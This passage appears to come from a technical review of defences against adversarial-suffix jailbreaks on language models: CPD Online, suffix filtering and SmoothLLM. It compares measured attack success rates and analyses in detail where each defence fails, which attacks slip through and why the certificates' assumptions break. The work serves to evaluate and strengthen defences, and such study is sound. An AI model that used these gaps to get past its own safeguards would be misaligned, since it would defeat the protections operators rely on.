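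Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show a typical threshold of 43.9 for LLaMA-2-7B. If the total starts at zero, a 20-token suffix would have to score about 2.2 per token to reach that threshold, and a suffix that scored 1 per token would need 44 tokens. In their averaged traces, the total climbs abruptly after a GCG suffix begins and more gradually after a fluent one.

With k = 0, long benign prompts could cause false alarms. If the scores in a benign prompt were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the total would still reach 43.9 after about 2,000 tokens on average. Real scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a threshold tuned on short questions may well be too low for a prompt that contains a pasted report. The usual remedy is a larger k. However, raising k to 0.5 lowered the F1 score on all six models that Alshaalan and Rodrigues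 tested, and on two of them the detector then scored below the best windowed perplexity filter.

### Results on fluent suffixes

The main test used 1,012 attacks from five automated methods: 200 from GCG, 200 from AutoDAN, 312 from AdvPrompter, 100 from BEAST and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA. AutoDAN builds a suffix one token at a time and is designed to keep it readable. AdvPrompter trains a small language model to write suffixes. BEAST uses beam search, which extends several candidates in parallel. AutoDAN-HGA recombines its best candidates with a genetic algorithm.

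Alshaalan and Rodrigues paired these with the 1,012 benign prompts matched for perplexity, so by design, whole-prompt perplexity could not distinguish the two sets. They compared CPD Online at k = 0 with the best of five window sizes for each model.

| Model | AUROC, whole-prompt perplexity | F1 / AUROC, best windowed filter | F1 / AUROC, CPD Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
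| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

Half of the prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Compared with that baseline, the increase from 0.74 to 0.82 on LLaMA-2-7B is a real improvement, but F1 showed practically no improvement on Vicuna-7B.

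Entropy doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain. On LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran CUSUM on surprisal, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated.

| Method on LLaMA-2-7B | F1 with surprisal | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Adding up the scores helped a great deal with either signal, and surprisal did better than entropy both times. The researchers say they kept entropy because only entropy allows a baseline from the system prompt. It isn't obvious why surprisal wouldn't, since the model also assigns a probability to every token of the system prompt. On this evidence, an operator choosing between the two should try surprisal first.

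The detector also usually raised its alarms in the right place. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks on which it fired only inside the suffix, and the other 20.4% were benign. For windowed filters, the share of flagged prompts with alarms only inside the suffix was between 17% and 46%. This comparison somewhat disadvantages windowed filters, because it doesn't count alarms from windows that straddled the start of the suffix. Counting those alarms raises their share to between 55% and 66%, which is still clearly worse.

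However, the 79.6% measures where the alarm went off, not how close the estimated onset was to the true one. An alarm can go off well inside a suffix while the last zero, which marks the estimated onset, lies far back in the user's ordinary text. Anyone who wanted to cut the prompt at the estimated onset would need to know how far it was from the true one.

### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

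In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 724 attacks and just under 800 benign prompts, and made the benign prompts progressively stranger. They retuned the thresholds each time to maximize F1.

| Perplexity of benign prompts | CPD Online: attacks caught / false positives | 15-token windows: attacks caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to fluent attacks | 84% / 29% | 82% / 37% |
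| Twice as high | 83% / 20% | 80% / 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% / 18% | 100% / 99% |

As the benign prompts grew more surprising, the windowed filter performed far worse while CPD Online improved, which is good evidence that CPD Online measures something other than odd text. But its false positive rate of 18% to 29% is far too high for it to be used alone. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise roughly 210 to 350 false alarms for each attack it caught.

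Alshaalan and Rodrigues excluded Swahili and Finnish from these benign prompts because the way tokenizers split those languages had extreme effects. Speakers of such languages might see even more false alarms. The baseline comes from the system prompt, not the start of the user's message, so a harmless message with high entropy throughout can raise the total from its first token.

CPD Online doesn't require adjusting a model's weights, but someone still has to set its threshold. In the main test, the researchers tuned the threshold on labelled examples of the same five attacks they used for scoring. To test unfamiliar attacks, they left out one attack at a time, tuned the threshold on the others and tested on the one left out. The average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, and CPD Online went from leading the windowed filters to trailing them by 0.01 to 0.02.

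Much of that fall in F1 comes from the mix of prompts, because the test with one method left out had only 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 benign prompts. A detector that caught 84% of attacks and flagged 22% of benign prompts would have an F1 of about 0.82 on the balanced set, but 0.57 with 200 attacks. The lost lead is more informative because both detectors were tested on the same mix, although the windowed filter had the advantage of using whichever window size turned out best for each attack. AUROC stayed close to 0.9 for both, so the detectors still ranked unfamiliar attacks fairly well.

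Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge several other limits. The proofs that CUSUM is optimal assume independent observations and a proper likelihood ratio, and token entropies provide neither. The detector also needs token probabilities. It covers only strings at the end of a user's message, so text at the beginning and instructions planted in retrieved documents remain untested.

The models are also old, with LLaMA-2 and Vicuna dating from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. The evidence for newer models is only indirect. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measured whether next-token entropy tended to rise or fall over the prompt in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma. It estimated the entropy at intermediate layers by applying the model's final output step early. The harmful prompts were mostly plain requests from standard benchmarks, without suffixes.

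Their best trend measure, taken about two-thirds of the way through the layers, separated these requests from ordinary chat prompts with an average AUROC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. But harmful requests were associated with falling entropy on Llama and Qwen and rising entropy on Gemma, so looking only for rises, as CPD Online does, isn't reliable across models. A second trend measure was weaker at the final layer on all three models, and CPD Online calculates entropy from the model's final output.

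When Nikolenko and colleagues switched to harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUROC dropped to between 0.35 and 0.44, worse than chance. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They haven't yet compared the signal with simpler measures such as prompt length, so it may just be tracking one of those.

### Screening prompts for a guard model

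A detector with many false alarms can still save computation if an alarm only triggers a closer check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried using CPD Online to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, which took about half a second per prompt on a high-end graphics processor. LLaMA Guard checks a prompt only if the prompt's highest running total crosses a threshold, and the system blocks the prompt only if LLaMA Guard also classifies it as unsafe.

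Of the 17,297 prompts tested, 724 (4.2%) were suffix attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, the gate avoided 22% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% of calls to the second. A higher threshold avoided 42% and 34%, with the same F1 to two decimal places. The best windowed filters, chosen by the same rule, avoided 18% and 14%.

F1 can stay the same while more attacks get through. With the first version of the guard and the higher threshold, precision rose from 0.77 to 0.81 and recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82. The system blocked fewer users but missed roughly 20 more of the 724 attacks. Some operators would accept that trade-off, though a gate of this kind can never catch an attack that the guard would have missed.

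A bigger risk is that the gate may miss kinds of attack that this test left out. Every attack in the stream had an optimised suffix, which is what CPD Online looks for. A semantic jailbreak or a plain harmful request might cause no lasting rise in entropy, and the gate would then not send it to a guard model that could have recognised it. The 4.2% share of attacks is also high for attacks with optimised suffixes. The researchers based it on the share of toxic and unsafe messages in real chat logs, and very few of those are likely to contain such a suffix.

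### Cutting the suffix out

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes a system that detects an adversarial suffix and removes it before the language model reads the prompt. The system first splits the prompt into sentence-like segments, using a model that doesn't rely on punctuation. A small classifier based on BERT, a 2018 language model, then labels each segment as benign or adversarial. The system deletes the adversarial segments and passes the rest to the language model. It can instead raise a warning without deleting anything.

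Two rules reduce false alarms. If the classifier flags one segment between two benign ones, the system keeps that segment, since an adversarial suffix rarely sits in the middle of ordinary text. It also keeps any segment that contains only a listed word, by default "question" or "answer".

Khachaturov and Mullins trained the classifier on ordinary instructions paired with suffixes from a collection of about 419,000, generated by GCG and by AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write GCG-style suffixes. On segments held back from training, the classifier's F1 was 98.4%. They also tested the whole system on harmful requests with new suffixes from four versions of AmpleGCG. They tried 20 suffixes per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

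| Target model | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, newer AmpleGCG | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer AmpleGCG | 18.4% | 3.9% |

These are large reductions, especially since the attacker had 20 tries. But the paper's abstract gives the remaining success rate as below 4%, and for GPT-3.5 it was 16.9%. Khachaturov and Mullins blame GPT-3.5's poor safety training. Yet the model answered only 2.7% of the harmful requests when they had no suffix, so most of the 16.9% must come from what the filter let through. In one failure, the filter removed most of a suffix but left two ordinary words, which were enough to get an answer.

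The filter removed the suffix completely in 76.4% of cases and deleted the entire prompt, including the request, in another 2.9%. Other researchers had designed two variants of the attack to get past perplexity filters. On a sample of 50 requests to GPT-3.5, the filter reduced the variants' success rates from 80% and 78% to 18% and 16%.

The filter can delete part of a harmless prompt, and the user may not know why the answer makes no sense. Khachaturov and Mullins measured this risk by testing accuracy on standard benchmarks. On mathematics problems and factual questions, accuracy changed by no more than 1.5%. On WinoGrande, where a model must work out what a word in a sentence refers to, it fell by 3.9% with one model and 5.1% with another. A 5% drop is noticeable for a filter that runs on every prompt, although Khachaturov and Mullins describe the overall effect as minimal.

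The system needs little compute and memory, with about 387 million parameters across its two models and 1.7 GB of graphics memory. Unlike CPD Online, it doesn't need token probabilities, so it can work with closed commercial models. But its training suffixes and the attacks in the test all came from GCG and its descendants, so the results don't show how it would handle the readable suffixes that CPD Online was built for. Khachaturov and Mullins themselves expect it to miss hand-written jailbreaks that have no distinct suffix to remove.

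## SmoothLLM: random edits and a majority vote

SmoothLLM makes small random changes to the whole prompt, so a defender doesn't have to find an adversarial suffix before disrupting it. The changes are meant to stop the suffix from working while leaving an ordinary request understandable. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Robey and colleagues published the final version in a journal in 2025 and toned down the abstract, replacing the preprint's claim to be state of the art with one of "improved robustness".

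### How fragile GCG suffixes are

Robey and colleagues ran GCG on the harmful requests in AdvBench. The suffixes worked on 98% of requests against Vicuna and about 51% against Llama-2. When the researchers changed a small, randomly chosen share of the characters in each suffix, most of the attacks failed. This is probably because GCG chooses its tokens to work together. Changing one character often makes the tokenizer split the surrounding text differently, so the model receives several tokens that GCG didn't choose.

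It's less clear how fragile the suffixes are, because the accounts differ. According to the preprint's main text, the attack's success rate falls below 1% when insertions or patches change 10% of the characters, and Pratap and colleagues repeat this. But in the caption of the accompanying figure, the drop is attributed to swaps. In a DebugML blog post, SmoothLLM's developers mention insertions and swaps, and claim only a tenfold drop in the success rate.

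A figure below 1% looks too low for a single edited copy. Another experiment used two copies of each prompt, each with 10% of its characters swapped. The defence fails there only if both copies jailbreak the model, and it failed on 13.9% of the attacks on Vicuna. At least 13.9% of single copies must therefore have counted as jailbreaks, and the share could be as high as 37% if all the suffixes were equally fragile (0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.14). Some of these may be judging errors, but it's safer to say that the suffixes mostly stop working than that they nearly always do.

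SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once a fixed number of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

### The algorithm

SmoothLLM has two main settings, the number of copies, N, and the percentage of characters to edit, q. For each prompt, it does the following:

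1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Edit q% of the characters in each copy, choosing the places and the new characters at random.
3. Run the model on every copy to get N replies.
4. Give each reply a score of 1 if the judge considers it a jailbreak and 0 if not.
5. Take a vote. The verdict is 1 if more than half of the scores are 1, and otherwise 0, so a tie counts as safe.
6. Pick at random one of the replies whose score matches the verdict, and send it to the user.

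SmoothLLM can edit a copy in three ways. With q at 10%, it makes three edits to the 33-character prompt "Please water the plants on Friday".

| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Adds random characters at scattered places | Plea7se water tkhe plants on Fri4day |
| Swap | Replaces characters at scattered places | Plea7e water tke plants on Fri4ay |
| Patch | Replaces one unbroken run of characters | Please water 7k4 plants on Friday |

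The new characters come from a set of 100 that includes letters, digits, punctuation and spaces.

SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts. It spreads swaps and insertions evenly, so with q at 10% they affect about 10% of the suffix, regardless of how much ordinary text surrounds it. This is an advantage over whole-prompt perplexity, where a long document can dilute the suffix's effect.

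Patches lack that advantage because all the changes fall in one place. The average attack on Llama-2 was 168 characters long, including a 96-character suffix. A 10% patch would be 16 characters wide and would miss such a suffix completely about 37% of the time.

SmoothLLM is based on randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers in which the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the label the classifier gives most often. Replies from a language model have no labels to count, so SmoothLLM needs a judge to reduce each one to a yes or no. Image defences of this kind need hundreds or thousands of copies, whereas Robey and colleagues generally used 20 or fewer.

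### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model for a message that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords, and adds a GCG suffix that gets the model to comply. Someone else asks what to cook with leftover rice. SmoothLLM makes five copies of each prompt.

The judge here comes from the code that Robey and colleagues released. It searches each reply for 13 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an", and counts the reply as a jailbreak if it contains none of them.

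| Copy | Reply to the attack | Score | Reply to the rice question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm sorry, but…" | 0 | Recipe for fried rice | 1 |
| 2 | "I cannot help with…" | 0 | Recipe for rice pudding | 1 |
| 3 | The fraudulent message | 1 | Recipe for fried rice | 1 |
| 4 | "I'm sorry, but…" | 0 | "As an easy supper, try…" | 0 |
| 5 | "I cannot write…" | 0 | Recipe for rice soup | 1 |
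| Verdict | 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 1 |

In the attack's third copy, the edits happen to miss the characters the attack depends on, so the model complies. The other four replies are refusals, and SmoothLLM returns one of them because they are the majority.

The judge labels the harmless rice question "jailbroken" because it only checks for refusals and counts every other answer as a jailbreak. It also misclassifies the fourth reply as a refusal because it contains the words "As an". Neither error matters much here, since the user still gets one of the other four recipes. A judge that detects harmful content, such as Llama Guard, would score all five recipes 0, and the user would also get a recipe.

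### What happens when most copies are jailbroken

SmoothLLM does not block a prompt when most of the edited copies jailbreak the model. Robey's comparison of the method to a security guard who double-checks each question, in Penn Engineering's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, could suggest that it does.

In that case, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer. If the suffix had survived in three of the five copies above, the verdict would have been 1, and the attacker would have received one of the three fraudulent messages. Both the released code and an independent version by Floyed (2024), *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, work this way.

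A GCG attack is recognizable because the model complies with the original prompt but refuses most of the edited copies. SmoothLLM never runs the model on the original prompt, so it cannot detect this difference. To flag attacks, an operator would have to generate one more reply, to the unedited prompt, and compare it with the others.

Blocking every prompt with a verdict of 1 wouldn't work with the refusal list, because it would block the rice question and nearly everything else the model is willing to answer. It could work with a judge that recognises harmful content, but the operator would then be detecting attacks from the model's output, which doesn't require editing the prompt.

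### Results against GCG

Robey and colleagues cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama-2 using swaps and more than six copies. With q at 10%, even two copies lowered it a lot.

| Model | No defence | Insert, N = 2 | Swap, N = 2 | Patch, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama-2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Two copies do so well partly because a tie counts as safe. If each copy has a probability p of jailbreaking the model, a defence with two copies fails only if both jailbreak it, with probability p². With three copies, it fails if at least two jailbreak the model, with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is higher than p² for any p between 0 and 1, so adding a third copy weakens the defence. Floyed's version uses three copies by default.

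The headline figures are also somewhat flattering, because the main chart shows each model's best result across five values of q and six values of N. An operator has to choose these settings before seeing the attacks. The DebugML blog post reports that GCG's success rate on Vicuna stayed below 5% with 12 copies and q anywhere from 5% to 15%, which is a less impressive figure but covers a wider range of settings.

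On commercial models attacked with suffixes made for Vicuna, SmoothLLM again brought the success rate below 1%. That was a real improvement for GPT-3.5, where the rate had been 28.7%, but it means very little for two early versions of Claude, because the suffixes had worked only 1.3% and 1.6% of the time with no defence.

A separate comparison used a different set of harmful requests, with fixed settings of ten copies and q at 5%. The figures are attack success rates.

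| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% | 23.75% |
| GCG, non-dictionary words removed | 10% | 0% | 4% | 1% | 3.75% |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0.75% |
| PAIR, no defence | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% | 53% |
| PAIR, non-dictionary words removed | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% | 53% |
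| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% | 35.75% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% | 21.25% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all the GCG attacks here, even without selecting the best setting. However, the perplexity filter did just as well without needing ten replies per prompt. Even deleting every word that isn't in a dictionary stopped most of the attacks. If GCG were the only threat, SmoothLLM's extra replies would be hard to justify.

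### Results against PAIR

SmoothLLM's results against PAIR are the better argument for it. It reduced PAIR's average success rate by 60%, while the perplexity filter reduced it by 32%. Nearly all of the filter's reduction came from GPT-3.5. On the other three models combined, the filter reduced PAIR's success by only 6%, and SmoothLLM by 46%.

This is a bit surprising, since PAIR's prompts are readable English and contain no fragile string for the edits to break. Typos may weaken the persuasion, or they may make the request harder to understand, in which case harmless users would get worse answers too. SmoothLLM still let through nearly half of the PAIR attacks on Vicuna and a quarter of those on GPT-4. The developers later worked with other researchers on a version that rewrites the prompt instead of adding typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*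 (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes this version.

A more recent test gives weaker results. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared SmoothLLM with a method of their own. They also measured how often the models followed precise instructions in harmless prompts. Each cell gives the figure without a defence, then the figure with SmoothLLM.

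| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 38.1% → 19.8% |
| Llama-2 | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 36.6% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 61.6% → 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 56% → 34% | 63.2% → 44.0% |

Lin and colleagues had a reason to want SmoothLLM to look bad, and they used a smaller version of Vicuna than SmoothLLM's developers did. Even so, it is worrying that SmoothLLM stopped only about four in ten of the GCG attacks that would otherwise have worked on Qwen2.5, the newest of these models. In the same test, a perplexity filter stopped all of them and barely affected the models' ability to follow instructions.

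All the GCG results above come from suffixes that researchers optimised against undefended models, so they don't show what an attacker who knows about SmoothLLM could do.

### The cost in computation

SmoothLLM runs the model N times for every prompt, including harmless ones. If the judge is itself a language model, it has to run N times as well. The user may also wait longer for the first word, because the vote can't happen until the judge has evaluated the replies.

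The delay can be small on hardware with enough capacity to process the copies in parallel. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Vicuna with swaps, two copies took 3.7 seconds per prompt and ten took 4.2 seconds. But parallel processing doesn't reduce the total computation, and an operator who pays another company for each reply still pays for all ten.

Robey and colleagues describe SmoothLLM as needing little computation compared with the attack it defends against. GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, which takes roughly 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. The comparison is fair for a single prompt but misleading for a whole service, because the attacker may be able to reuse the suffix, while the operator must run the defence on every prompt. With ten copies, the defence adds nine queries per prompt, so it matches the attack's total after about 28,000 prompts, which a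 popular chatbot would receive very quickly.

### The cost in accuracy

SmoothLLM also adds typos to every user's prompt before the model answers it. With q at 10%, about four in ten five-letter words contain at least one changed character. The model can often guess a misspelt word, but it may have no way to tell that a digit in a sum or a symbol in a program has changed.

Robey and colleagues measured the damage on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results with q at 5%.

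| Setting | Llama-2, swap | Llama-2, patch | Vicuna, swap | Vicuna, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| N = 2 | 55.1% | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.2% |
| N = 20 | 64.3% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 71.9% |

In its main text, SmoothLLM reports that Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with patches. The success rates below 1% against GCG are for swaps, which lowered accuracy to 64.3%, so an operator can't get that protection with the accuracy reported for patches.

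The two-copy setting looks even worse. Robey and colleagues promote it as a large gain in safety for one extra query, but with swaps at q = 5%, it left Llama-2 only five points above guessing. The safety figures for two copies used a higher q of 10%.

It is odd that accuracy improves with more copies, because SmoothLLM returns one reply at random, and a random reply out of 20 should be no more accurate on average than a random reply out of two. The paper attributes the improvement to a better estimate of the majority vote, so perhaps its tests used the most common answer instead. That would make sense for multiple-choice questions but not for a request to write a letter. If the tests did use the most common answer, the figures for two copies may be a better guide to what ordinary users would experience.

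The SmoothLLM paper describes the scores on two other tests as particularly close with and without the defence, which is too generous. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 33.8% to 24.8% with swaps and N at 20, about the 25% expected from guessing. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, both models scored only 52% to 53% without any defence. Guessing would score 50%, so the defence had little accuracy to reduce.

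SmoothLLM also worsens performance on open-ended tasks. In Lin and colleagues' test, it roughly halved the share of instructions that the three open models followed. These instructions can depend on small details. In one of their examples, the user asks for a letter written entirely in lowercase. After random edits to the prompt, Vicuna wrote an otherwise good letter that used capitals.

### When the judge misreads a confused reply

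With four or fewer copies, Robey and colleagues sometimes measured a higher attack success rate at q = 20% than at lower values of q, although more editing should destroy more suffixes and so lower the rate.

The cause was the list of refusal phrases. Changing a fifth of a prompt's characters can garble it so badly that the model replies that the question is a series of unrelated words and symbols. That reply is harmless, but the judge counts it as a jailbreak because it doesn't contain "I'm sorry" or any other phrase on the list. Robey and colleagues call the point where this begins the incoherency threshold, and advise setting q low enough for the prompt to keep its meaning.

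These errors can also change which reply the user receives, because the vote depends on the same judgements. Suppose that of five replies to an attack, two are refusals, two say that the question makes no sense, and one is harmful. A reliable judge would count one jailbreak, so SmoothLLM would return a safe reply. The refusal list counts three, so SmoothLLM picks at random from those three and has a one-in-three chance of returning the harmful one.

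A judge that misses harmful content causes the opposite problem. If it scores enough harmful replies as safe, the majority vote is safe, and SmoothLLM may return one of those harmful replies. In the released code, the same function runs the vote and scores the final answer, so the researcher would record that successful attack as a failure. Robey and colleagues list Llama Guard as their judge for PAIR, and Chao and colleagues found that it misses many real jailbreaks. A fair evaluation would use a different, more accurate judge for the final score.

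### A variant that answers the original prompt

Robey and colleagues propose a variant to avoid giving users answers to misspelt prompts. The verdict is "jailbroken" only if every edited copy jailbreaks the model. If the verdict is "safe", the model answers the original prompt.

As described, this variant seems to remove the protection altogether. If a GCG suffix works on the original prompt but fails in nine of ten edited copies, the verdict is "safe", so the model answers the original prompt with the suffix intact and produces the harmful answer. If all ten copies jailbreak the model, the variant returns one of those harmful replies, so in both cases the attacker does at least as well as with no defence.

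Robey and colleagues report that, on Vicuna, the variant reduced the attack success rate from 58% to 0% for GCG and from 82% to 43% for PAIR. They also found that the model followed instructions as well as it did with no defence, whatever the value of q.

They may have scored the vote rather than the answer the user would receive, or written the rule down backwards. Lin and colleagues use a similar rule in the opposite direction. Their system answers the original prompt only if the model was willing to answer most of the edited copies, and otherwise returns one of the refusals. With a judge that recognises refusals, that rule would stop most GCG attacks and still give harmless users an answer to their unedited prompt, which fits both reported results.

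The code that Robey and colleagues released contains only the standard version, so it doesn't settle the matter. Anyone building the variant should use Lin and colleagues' rule and check both the vote and the answer that users receive.

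## What SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee proves

Robey and colleagues derived a formula for how often SmoothLLM should stop a suffix attack. Researchers call such a proved lower bound a certificate. The derivation is sound apart from a misprint, but it relies on an assumption that real attacks only roughly meet. Most of the later theory is an attempt to loosen that assumption.

### Image classifiers and prompts

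Randomized smoothing, the image defence that SmoothLLM is based on, gets its guarantee from adding random noise to copies of a picture. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, its noisy copies are still statistically very similar to those of the original, so the share that receives each label can't change much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculated exactly how much it can change in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If there are two possible labels and the classifier gives the leading one to a share p of the noisy copies, no alteration smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change which label leads. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16, on a scale where changing one pixel by the full range of brightness counts as 1. The theorem assumes nothing about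 the classifier, and the defender can estimate p for any picture by running the classifier on noisy copies.

Doing the same for text is hard because noise can't blur a changed word the way it blurs a changed pixel. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, tried hiding a random selection of the prompt's tokens in each copy. They report that, with 70% of tokens left visible, their system is safe against changes to an average of 14.6 tokens in tests with GCG. But a single changed token would be visible in 70% of the copies, so an attacker could in principle control the majority with one change. The inequality in their theorem is weaker than the one their proof derives, and the proof's inequality certifies nothing with 70% of tokens visible. To certify even one changed token, the system would have to hide more than half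 of the prompt. With 90% hidden, the proof's inequality could cover about six tokens, fewer than the roughly 20 in a GCG suffix, but the model's score on a standard knowledge test fell to 34%, from 68% with nearly everything visible.

SmoothLLM uses random edits and a vote, but its guarantee comes from the assumption that the attack is fragile, not from the edits themselves. Under that assumption, the guarantee is a calculation of how often random edits will break the attack.

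### The fragility assumption

Robey and colleagues call an adversarial suffix k-unstable if the attack still works when fewer than k of the suffix's characters change and fails when k or more change. If k is 5, the attack still works after any four characters change and fails after any five do.

Taken literally, k-instability is almost impossible to satisfy. If two suffixes of the same length both work on the same request and differ in at least k characters, neither is k-unstable, because changing k or more characters of one can produce the other, which still works. But the proof only requires that k or more random changes break the attack, and random edits almost never turn one working suffix into another.

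The proof also assumes that editing the harmful request has no effect on whether the attack works. SmoothLLM edits the whole prompt, including the request, but the definition covers only changes to the suffix. The assumption probably doesn't weaken the guarantee, since garbling the request usually makes a harmful answer less likely.

A defender who receives a new prompt can't check whether the guarantee's assumption holds. The value of k depends on the particular suffix and model, and the defender doesn't know where the suffix starts or whether there is one. Semantic jailbreaks have no suffix. Pratap and colleagues point out that when an attack doesn't fit the assumption, the guarantee no longer applies and protection depends entirely on the model's own behaviour.

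### The chance that one copy is safe

The derivation has two steps. The first finds α, the probability that a single edited copy does not jailbreak the model.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, the last s of which are the suffix, and SmoothLLM picks M characters at random to swap. The number that fall in the suffix, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items from a mixed collection without putting any back:

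P(X = i) = C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the ways to pick i characters from the suffix and the rest from the request, and the bottom counts all the ways to pick M characters.

SmoothLLM draws each new character at random from a set of 100, so 1 time in 100 a swap puts back the same character. The formula for α therefore multiplies each P(X = i) by the probability that at least k of those i swaps change a character, and sums the results for every i from k upwards. If every swap changed a character, α would be the probability that X is at least k.

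The SmoothLLM paper prints C(M, i) where C(s, i) should be. With the lengths used below, the probabilities from the misprinted formula would add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1. The paper's charts show high success probabilities, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

For Llama-2, the average attack was 168 characters long, including a suffix of 95 or 96 characters (the paper gives both figures). With q at 10%, SmoothLLM swaps 16 characters, of which an average of 9 fall in the suffix. If k is 5, nearly every copy gets enough edits, and α is 0.991. If k is 12, at least 12 of the 16 swaps must land in the suffix and produce a different character, which is unlikely, and α is only 0.087.

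### The vote

The second step turns α into the defence success probability (DSP), the probability that SmoothLLM's final reply is not a jailbreak. SmoothLLM edits each copy independently, so the number of safe copies follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. A tie counts as safe, so the defence succeeds if at least half of the copies are safe:

DSP = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

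Here are the results for the Llama-2 lengths with ten copies and q at 10%.

| k | α, one copy safe | DSP, ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.991 | above 0.999999999 |
| 8 | 0.780 | 0.990 |
| 9 | 0.598 | 0.831 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.344 |
| 12 | 0.087 | 0.0009 |

At k = 5, a single copy fails to stop the attack about 1 time in 110, and the vote reduces that to about 1 time in 9 billion. At k = 12, a single copy stops the attack only 8.7% of the time, and the vote reduces that to 0.09%. With an odd number of copies, voting helps when α, the probability that a single copy stops the attack, is above one half and hurts when it is below. With an even number, ties count as successes for the defence, which lowers the turning point slightly, to about 0.42 for ten copies. As N grows, the defence success probability (DSP) approaches 1 if α is above one half and 0 if it is below.

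Robey and colleagues plot the guarantee only for k = 2, 5 and 8, and α is above one half for all three at q = 10%. If k were 12, a defender would need to raise q to about 13% just to get α above one half, and the extra edits would worsen the answers other users get.

The measured results are weak evidence that k is above 5. With two copies and a k of 5, fewer than 1 in 10,000 attacks would get through, but 3.1% did in the test on Llama-2 with q at 10%, or about 6% of those that worked without a defence. If every suffix had the same k, it would have to be slightly above 8 to produce that rate. Some of those successes may be judging errors, though.

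A 16-character patch can start in 153 places, and from 91 of them it covers at least five characters of the suffix, so α is about 0.59 for k = 5, far below the 0.991 for swaps. For k = 12, α only falls to 0.55, because a patch that hits the suffix usually lands entirely inside it. Patches therefore work less well than swaps against fragile suffixes and better against tough ones, although a DSP of 0.73 with ten copies is a weak guarantee.

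Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result, describes the effect of voting. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority. *Jury Theorems*, a survey of such results, calls the independence assumption "highly problematic", even for voters who never talk. But the assumption is reasonable for edited copies of one fixed prompt, because a random number generator makes the edits.

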